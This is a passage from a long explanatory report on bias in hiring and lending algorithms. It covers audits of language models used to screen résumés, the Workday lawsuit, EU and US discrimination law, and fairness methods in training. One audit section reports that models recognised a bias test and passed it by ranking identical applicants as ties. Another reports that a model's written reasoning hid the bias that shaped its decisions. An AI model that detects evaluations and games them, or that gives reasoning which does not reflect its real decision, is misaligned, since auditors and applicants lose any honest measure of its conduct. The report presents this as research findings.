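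The European Union has taken a position between these two. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. American regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers. They also noted higher false positive rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

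The UK's policing minister has promised a new law on facial recognition cameras, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the cameras until Parliament has passed a law on them. In June 2026 the force instead announced that it would extend their use to Soho and the West End by the end of the year.

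## Hiring software from Amazon's résumé model to the Workday lawsuit

Employers cannot check hiring software the way developers check facial recognition, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A model trained on an employer's records of past applicants and hires can learn old prejudices along with real signs of ability. Amazon ran into this problem in 2015 with an experimental recruiting tool.

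### Amazon's résumé model

In 2014, an Amazon team began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and gave lower ratings to graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The team had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

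Amazon edited the software to treat the women-related terms as neutral. The people who spoke to Reuters said this did not guarantee that the software wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. An invented example shows why they were right to worry. A company's records show that it hired 30% of the 600 men and 10% of the 400 women who applied for a job. The word "executed" appears on half of the men's résumés and a quarter of the women's, and it made no difference to anyone's chances.

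| | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| "Executed" on the résumé | 300 men, 100 women | 90 men, 10 women (25%) |
| No "executed" | 300 men, 300 women | 90 men, 30 women (20%) |

A model given neither the applicant's sex nor the word "women's" will still learn that "executed" predicts being hired, because the word predicts that the applicant is a man. The developers could delete that word too, but many other words also weakly predict the applicant's sex.

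Amazon gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The tool was also returning results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The public accounts, which come from unnamed insiders, explain how the bias arose but include no error rates to show how large it was.

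### How a paired test works

Recruitment companies increasingly use language models, which learn from huge collections of text instead of one employer's records. Researchers have no list of past hires to search for prejudice, so they test the finished model. They give it two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's name, or in some other sign of race or sex, and compare the answers. This experiment is a version of Žliobaitė's twin test and, unlike the fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute, does not require a record of who turned out to be good at the job.

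Economists used the method on human recruiters first. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies, later found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

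*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the larger experiment for 14 language models. The researchers took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created 24,024 pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer yes or no to whether that applicant should get a phone interview.

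Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. A second test compared men and women in the same way. The table gives the gaps for six of the models in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Applicants accepted in the race test | Race gap | Sex gap |
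|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
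| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

When a model accepts most applicants, a small gap in acceptance rates can mean a much larger relative difference in rejection rates. GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everyone, so a gap of about two percentage points meant that it rejected applicants with Black-sounding names roughly a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names.

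Gao and colleagues describe the pattern as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' later rounds of training, in which a reward model often scores the answers, first overcorrected the bias in the original training text and then brought models closer to neutral. That may be right, but the evidence for the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5, the one 2023 model in the test. Not all of the newest models are close to neutral, and GLM-5.1 is an exception.

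A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment. Human rights law can allow preferential treatment, but only as a deliberate policy with a reason behind it. No employer chose these gaps, and most would not know about them.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits have found a strong preference for white and male names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. A recruiter can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and examined the closest 10%.

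Résumés with white names were selected significantly more often than those with Black names in 85.1% of the tests, and those with Black names more often in 8.6%. Men's names were selected significantly more often in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared only men, white names were selected more often in every test. These percentages count how often a preference was statistically detectable and do not measure its size, so they cannot be compared with the callback gaps above.

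The direction of the bias also depended on how the researchers chose the names. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, the results favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Some of the apparent preference for white names may therefore have been a preference for common ones. Such a preference would still put Black applicants at a disadvantage if they more often have names that are rare in the training text, and this would resemble indirect discrimination.

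The results also conflict because some audits change more than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version. Based on the whole résumé, every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

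But the male and female versions also described the candidates differently, in line with how people often describe women and men. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and swapped the descriptions between the male and female versions. They also had each model play two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. The male-style descriptions raised the estimate for all four models in this experiment, in both roles. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models when they played the recruiter, but for only one when they played the expert.

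In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men, but here, acting as an ordinary recruiter, it put salaries $899 higher for the male versions. Once the descriptions were the same, a man's name no longer raised its estimate by a detectable amount. The earlier test had measured the model's response to a name, while this one mostly measured its response to a style of writing. Real applicants' styles also differ. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and men's more often used words such as "repaired". A model that rewards words more common in men's résumés, as Amazon's did with "executed", could disadvantage women even if it ignored their names.

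### The newest models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) reports on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers sent the models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, changing only the name. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four.

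None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after the researchers applied a statistical correction, which they used because one or two of that many comparisons will usually look significant by chance. In hiring, for example, Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white-named ones, and callback rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. An enlarged version of the hiring test was precise enough to rule out even a modest penalty for Black names in the rankings. The ranking tests for loans and patients were less precise and could have missed a penalty of that size.

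Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest effect in the rankings of the race or sex suggested by an applicant's name, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which effect is larger. A company that lists applicants alphabetically could therefore favor people whose names start with A.

The models ranked four identical applications under different names as equal, and when the researchers asked what the request had been for, 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. But the ties make this form of test useless, because a model can pass it without choosing between applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing names across applications of different quality, and then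 only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test.

Even careful auditors can produce a false result. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded instructions on a smaller set of applications, the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. As a result, Black-named applicants seemed to receive much lower ratings, 0.32 points below white-named ones. Comparing the same applications under different names cut the gap to 0.01.

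All this makes it hard for an employer to choose a fair model from published results. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests on ten advanced models and found that the tests could detect bias but disagreed on which models were worse. One test found an advantage for younger candidates, while another found the opposite. Some of the disagreement may arise because models are unstable in general. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to rank applicants could react as strongly to edits unrelated to race or sex as to a change of name. An auditor who changes only names can mistake this instability for prejudice, so an audit also needs to test an irrelevant change, such as the hobbies Vohra and Ravikiran used.

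### Instructions and changes inside the model

An employer could tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in simple tests but often fails in more realistic ones. They tried four instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When the model saw only a résumé and a basic request, all four kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

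The researchers then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

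The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or sex changed, but its reasoning contained only ordinary comments about skills and experience. Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because models also favoured members of alumni groups from Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

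Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then moved every new set of activations, v, to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

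v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the position of the activations along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, b is 2, and every candidate ends up at 2. The rest of the activations stay the same. The researchers did the same for sex.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked for the colleges, although the researchers had found the direction from texts that stated race or signalled it through names. However, it lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two of the four models but by 3.7 points for the worst affected.

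The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on open models, and an employer who rents a model over the internet usually could not use it. The tests covered only Black and white men and women, and left out detailed job descriptions. The method also changes a finished model without changing its learning objective. Because it works by hiding race and sex, it cannot help against indirect discrimination, which is at issue in the main American lawsuit over hiring software.

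### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, saying that its software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Mobley and the plaintiffs who joined him want to represent other rejected applicants in a class action, but none of their allegations has been proved.

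People who believe they lost a job to discrimination normally sue the employer, but Mobley sued Workday, the software company. American employment discrimination laws also apply to an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be an agent, because employers had allegedly handed over to it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. If that argument succeeds, liability will reach the company that designs the model and can change it, while employers who buy a score often can't see how the software calculates it.

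A shared tool can also do more damage than one biased recruiter. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject half of all suitable applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten will reject a given suitable applicant is about 1 in 1,000. If they all follow the same score, the chance is 1 in 2. The parties to the lawsuit dispute whether Workday's customers relied on its software in this way.

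On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss a new version of the claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law does not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin ruled that the law could cover them because the company allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

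The judge also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people using "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. This would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main federal law against disability discrimination. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. That dismissal did not cover the allegations about Black applicants, women and people over 40.

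A paired test, in which an auditor submits two copies of a résumé and mentions a disability in only one, would probably miss discrimination of the kind alleged in the disability claim. Suppose 40% of applicants with a disability and 10% of other applicants have been out of work for a year or more, and the software rejects everyone with such a gap. Both copies of the résumé show the same work history, so the software gives them the same result. To find the problem, the auditor would have to know which real applicants were disabled and compare their rejection rate with that of the others. Even then, a court would have to consider whether the employer had a good enough reason to screen for gaps.

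Workday says the claims are false. According to its statement, the software looks "only at job qualifications", and the company tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. Looking only at qualifications does not fully answer the disability claim, because an employment gap can look like information about qualifications and still be a proxy for illness. The testing could answer it if it compares outcomes for disabled and non-disabled applicants. Workday also says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". The agency theory is much weaker if employers make those decisions themselves.

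Lin's rulings mean that the alleged conduct could break the law, but she has not found that it took place. The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when Bramwell (2026) reported in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* that it could have far-reaching consequences. Private lawsuits have become more important as federal agencies retreat from disparate impact rules, but few applicants can bring one. Surveys cited by Claims Journal suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, and rejected applicants often do not know that software played any part. People who never saw the advert because a platform's software showed it to others are even less likely to find out.

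## What European and American discrimination law asks of developers

A company that sells the same hiring model in Europe and the United States faces increasingly different rules. From December 2027, the European Union will require it to look for bias and act on what it finds. The US government has largely stopped treating unintended differences between groups as discrimination, and its lawyers now argue that some corrections for bias are illegal. Neither the EU nor the US specifies which fairness measure the company must meet.

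### The AI Act's duties on bias

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, scoring credit, deciding on public benefits and assessing whether someone will reoffend. The Act calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

*Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, governs the data a provider uses for training and testing. The provider must have procedures covering its design choices, where the data came from and how it prepared them. It must also state what the data are supposed to measure, examine them for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce that bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

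A rule like this would have made Impact Pro's developer write down that it was using cost as a measure of medical need. It would help less with the twelve-month lending rule, because the fault there was in the learning objective, not the data. The provider would have to catch that problem under Article 9, which requires it to manage risks to fundamental rights.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not have to do this assessment.

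Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Already in force |
| Duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
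| Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private company could therefore keep using an old hiring model for years without the provider having to examine its training data under Article 10.

### Equality law and the Framework Convention

The AI Act does not define discrimination. Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, which mainly means the equality directives and their test of whether a neutral rule is appropriate and necessary. The directives apply now, so the postponement does not make a discriminatory model lawful. They forbid racial discrimination in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services, but age and disability discrimination only in employment, although many countries' own laws go further.

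Regulators enforce the AI Act, mainly with orders and fines, while rejected applicants and borrowers sue under equality law. The 2026 amendments connect the two laws by letting national equality bodies obtain a system's documentation through the AI regulator when they need it for their work. That could help applicants who, like the Workday plaintiffs, cannot see how a score works.

Equality law can already put the burden of proof on an organisation that uses allegedly discriminatory software. A dark-skinned student complained that exam-monitoring software at the Free University in Amsterdam had not recognised her face properly. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, but the university rebutted that presumption by proving that the software had not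 disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. An organisation without test results would have had no evidence to rebut the presumption.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, has its own treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty binds only signatories that ratify it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

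Article 10 of the Convention requires states to ensure that AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination, and to take measures against inequality aimed at fair and equal outcomes. States must apply the Convention to public authorities and companies acting for them, but have more freedom in how they deal with the rest of the private sector. The Convention places no direct duties on developers, so their obligations depend on each ratifying state's own laws.

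### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law on indirect discrimination began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements had little to do with job performance and excluded more Black applicants than white ones. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

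Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less impact.

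For the first step, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb from the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. A group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 80 |
| Invited to interview | 60 | 36 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |

The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, so the agencies would generally treat the result as evidence of disparate impact. Inviting three more Black applicants would raise it to 0.81. With numbers this small, chance can determine whether an employer meets the threshold, so agencies and courts also consider statistical significance.

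The rule is a looser version of demographic parity. It doesn't account for whether the rejected applicants could do the job, which comes up only at the second step. It also compares selection rates, not rejection rates. If a model accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, so the model passes even though it rejects the second group four times as often. GPT-3.5's preference for white names in the paired tests would pass easily, with a ratio of about 0.98. But rejecting someone because their name signals their race is disparate treatment, and a passing ratio is not a defence.

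### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability. The order cannot repeal a statute, but it can stop the government from enforcing one. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped using disparate impact in their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

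The Justice Department's legal advisers went further on 9 June 2026. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), they concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into making decisions based on race. They would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination, with three limits:

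- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account.

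These limits would make a large difference to a case about a model. Suppose an employer screened applicants with the twelve-month rule from the lending example. A discrimination claim would fail in the United States because the fairer nine-month rule makes slightly more errors overall, and so does not work equally well. The claim might succeed in Europe, since de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that removing discrimination entirely can justify a marginal loss of overall performance.

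Some models could fail even the government's version of the test. Amazon's résumé tool, for example, favored résumés containing the word "executed", which is hard to connect with skill at any job. But an applicant would first have to discover this, and the second limit makes that harder.

The Office's reading of the statute is open to challenge. It takes "necessity" to mean little more than "helpful". For the third limit it relies on the phrase "equally effective" in *Wards Cove* (1989), a Supreme Court decision that Congress partly overturned in 1991. The 1991 law tells courts to judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The Office can reply that the phrase comes from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of it. The Office has stronger support in *Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court read a ban on discriminatory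 results in voting law as covering only cases that strongly suggest intent.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Title VII is unchanged and private plaintiffs can still sue, according to Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The Office also left age discrimination aside, so its reasoning does not cover older applicants' claims against Workday. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops testing for disparate impact because the government has lost interest may have no defence ready when an applicant sues.

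### Colorado and other states

Several states have kept or extended their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence. New York City requires annual audits of automated hiring tools. The audits must report each group's selection rate as a share of the highest group's rate, which is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

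Colorado went furthest and then drew back. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law with the Justice Department's support, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May, before the Act had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

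The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It keeps duties to disclose and document automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A Colorado developer will therefore have to tell people more about a model. The developer will have no specific duty under this law to make the model less biased, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

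The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Enforcement may start later. LawFuel reports that the court's suspension also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI to block the law. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

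### Breeze and the problem of ethnicity data

A developer who wants to correct a biased model usually needs to know which group each person belongs to. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, does not ask about ethnicity. It shows each user only a few profiles a day, chosen by an algorithm that predicts matches from profile texts and past likes and has no access to photographs. Some users complained that their suggestions lacked diversity, and Breeze came to suspect that its algorithm showed dark-skinned people less often. It took the problem to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions on discrimination are influential but not binding.

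The Institute ruled on 6 September 2023. It found no direct discrimination, since the algorithm had no data on ethnicity, but it found indirect discrimination, because a neutral method put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage and Breeze had offered no justification. Breeze was therefore obliged to prevent this discrimination. Breeze had also asked whether raising dark-skinned users' chances would count as positive discrimination, which Dutch law permits only under strict conditions. The Institute said it would not, because the change would make those users' position more equal rather than privileged.

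Nobody had measured the disadvantage. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Institute accepted Breeze's account of what its algorithm probably did, and that Breeze might have been able to justify the algorithm if it had tried. The ruling is also unclear about what Breeze must achieve. The Institute said that users may have ethnic preferences but that the app may not amplify them. In a simplified example, every light-skinned user has a 10% chance of matching with the person viewing the profile, and every dark-skinned user has an 8% chance.

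| How the app fills its few daily places | How often it shows dark-skinned users |
|---|---|
| Highest chance of a match first | Never |
| In proportion to the chance of a match | 80% as often as light-skinned users |
| Equal exposure | Equally often |

The first method amplifies a small difference in preferences into total exclusion. The second only reproduces the preferences, which the Institute's remark about amplification suggests may be acceptable. But the Institute also found that showing dark-skinned users less often is discriminatory, which suggests that only the third method is acceptable.

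To check any of this, Breeze would need its users' ethnicity, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans processing such data. Users can consent, but those who do may differ from those who refuse, which would make the measurements unreliable. The original AI Act made an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, which do not include dating apps. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze could instead make its algorithm favour popular profiles less, which requires no ethnicity data. That would remove the part of the disadvantage caused by amplifying popularity, but Breeze could not tell how much remained.

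The European Union has since widened the exception. Under the new Article 4a, providers and deployers of any AI system may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

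Breeze may now be able to use ethnicity data lawfully, but it would still have to persuade users to provide them. Two of the safeguards also have drawbacks. Keeping the data from other parties makes independent audits harder, so outside auditors may have to send tests for staff to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. A developer who deletes the data after correcting a bias would have to collect them again to notice if it returned, as Smart Check's did in a different form after the city thought it had corrected it.

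American employers can record applicants' race, and the *Uniform Guidelines* call for such records so that employers can measure impact. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using a separate threshold for each group, as Chouldechova suggests, would therefore be illegal for a hiring test.

### Whether correcting outcomes is equal treatment

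The American objection to correction is clearest in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

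From this, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals, so a firefighter who passed the exam and lost a promotion because of other people's race has been treated unequally, even if the group totals look fairer. It adds that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, often for reasons outside the employer's control, so employers liable for every gap will be tempted to hire by quota. In its view, even a rule that does not mention race is intentional discrimination if the employer chose it to change the racial balance. Taken literally, that would cover a developer who picked one of two race-blind models because it selected more Black applicants.

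*Ricci* itself gives developers more freedom. The majority said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Changing a learning objective before the model has scored anyone looks more like designing an exam than throwing out its results. Reweighting the training data by race, as Amsterdam did by nationality, is harder to classify, because the finished model applies the same formula to everyone but its designers used race to produce that formula.

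Defenders of correction dispute the Office's assumption that the existing result is neutral and any change to it is a favour to somebody. If the model is biased, the people it ranks too highly already have an advantage, and removing that advantage takes away nothing they were entitled to. Hilde Weerts and colleagues, whose work de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss, argue on these grounds that fixing a biased system is not positive discrimination. They also warn that European courts might disagree. Under current case law, judges would probably treat such a fix as a quota, which is lawful only if it is proportionate and leaves room for individual exceptions.

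The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights distinguishes correcting bias from favoring a group. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Institute rejected the plan as too blunt, then approved a version limited to disciplines in which fewer than 35% of staff were women. Unlike Breeze, the university openly favored one group, so it had to show that the preference was proportionate.

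A correction for bias is easier to defend if the developer can show that the original model was wrong about people. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness as the label, the white patients who lost places lost them to sicker patients, and the new model did not use race. That change is easy to defend as more accurate, whatever prompted it. Separate COMPAS thresholds for Black and white defendants would be much harder to defend on that ground, because a given score already corresponded to about the same risk of recorded reoffending in both groups.

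## Writing equal treatment into a training objective: a loan model worked through

Developers can correct a model's treatment of different groups by changing the data before training, the learning objective during training, or the decisions they base on the model's scores after training. A hypothetical lender can illustrate all three. Half of its applicants are immigrants and half are locals, and its team can choose from three rules.

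| Rule | Error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30 points |
| B | 12% | 12 points |
| C | 18% | 2 points |

The error is the share of applicants the rule gets wrong, either by refusing someone who would repay or by approving someone who would default. The gap is the approval rate for locals minus the rate for immigrants, so a gap of zero means demographic parity. Ordinary training minimizes only the error, so it selects A.

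### Reweighting the data

Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used for Smart Check, gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight:

weight = number of records expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number of records

Suppose the lender has records of 500 locals, of whom 400 repaid, and 500 immigrants, of whom 300 repaid. Overall, 70% repaid, so if origin made no difference, 350 people in each group would have repaid. An immigrant who repaid gets a weight of 350/300, or 1.17, and a local who repaid gets 350/400, or 0.88. The model's error now counts more in training when it refuses an immigrant who repaid than when it refuses a local who repaid.

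Reweighting is easy to do, but the team sets the weights before training and has no guarantee about the gap that results. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighted models often still had a substantial gap.

### Penalties and constraints

The team can instead put the gap into the learning objective and minimise

error + λ × gap

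where λ (lambda) is the amount of extra error the lender will accept to close the gap by one point. At λ = 0.2, the totals are 16 for A, 14.4 for B and 18.4 for C, so training picks B. Moving from A to B adds 2 points of error and removes 18 points of gap, which pays off once λ exceeds 2/18, or about 0.11. Moving from B to C adds 6 points of error and removes 10 points of gap, so C wins only when λ exceeds 0.6.

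It is hard to explain to a court or an applicant why λ should be 0.2 and not 0.7. A constraint is easier to state, because it sets a limit, ε (epsilon), on the gap:

minimise error subject to gap ≤ ε

The lender can use B if the limit is 12 points. Lowering the limit to 10 points leaves only C, which raises the error from 12% to 18%. The lender can avoid most of that increase by applying B to a random 80% of applicants and C to the rest. The gap is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points, and the error is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 18 = 13.2%.

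### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to compute such mixtures with ordinary training software. They treat the constrained problem as a game over the quantity

error + λ × (gap − ε)

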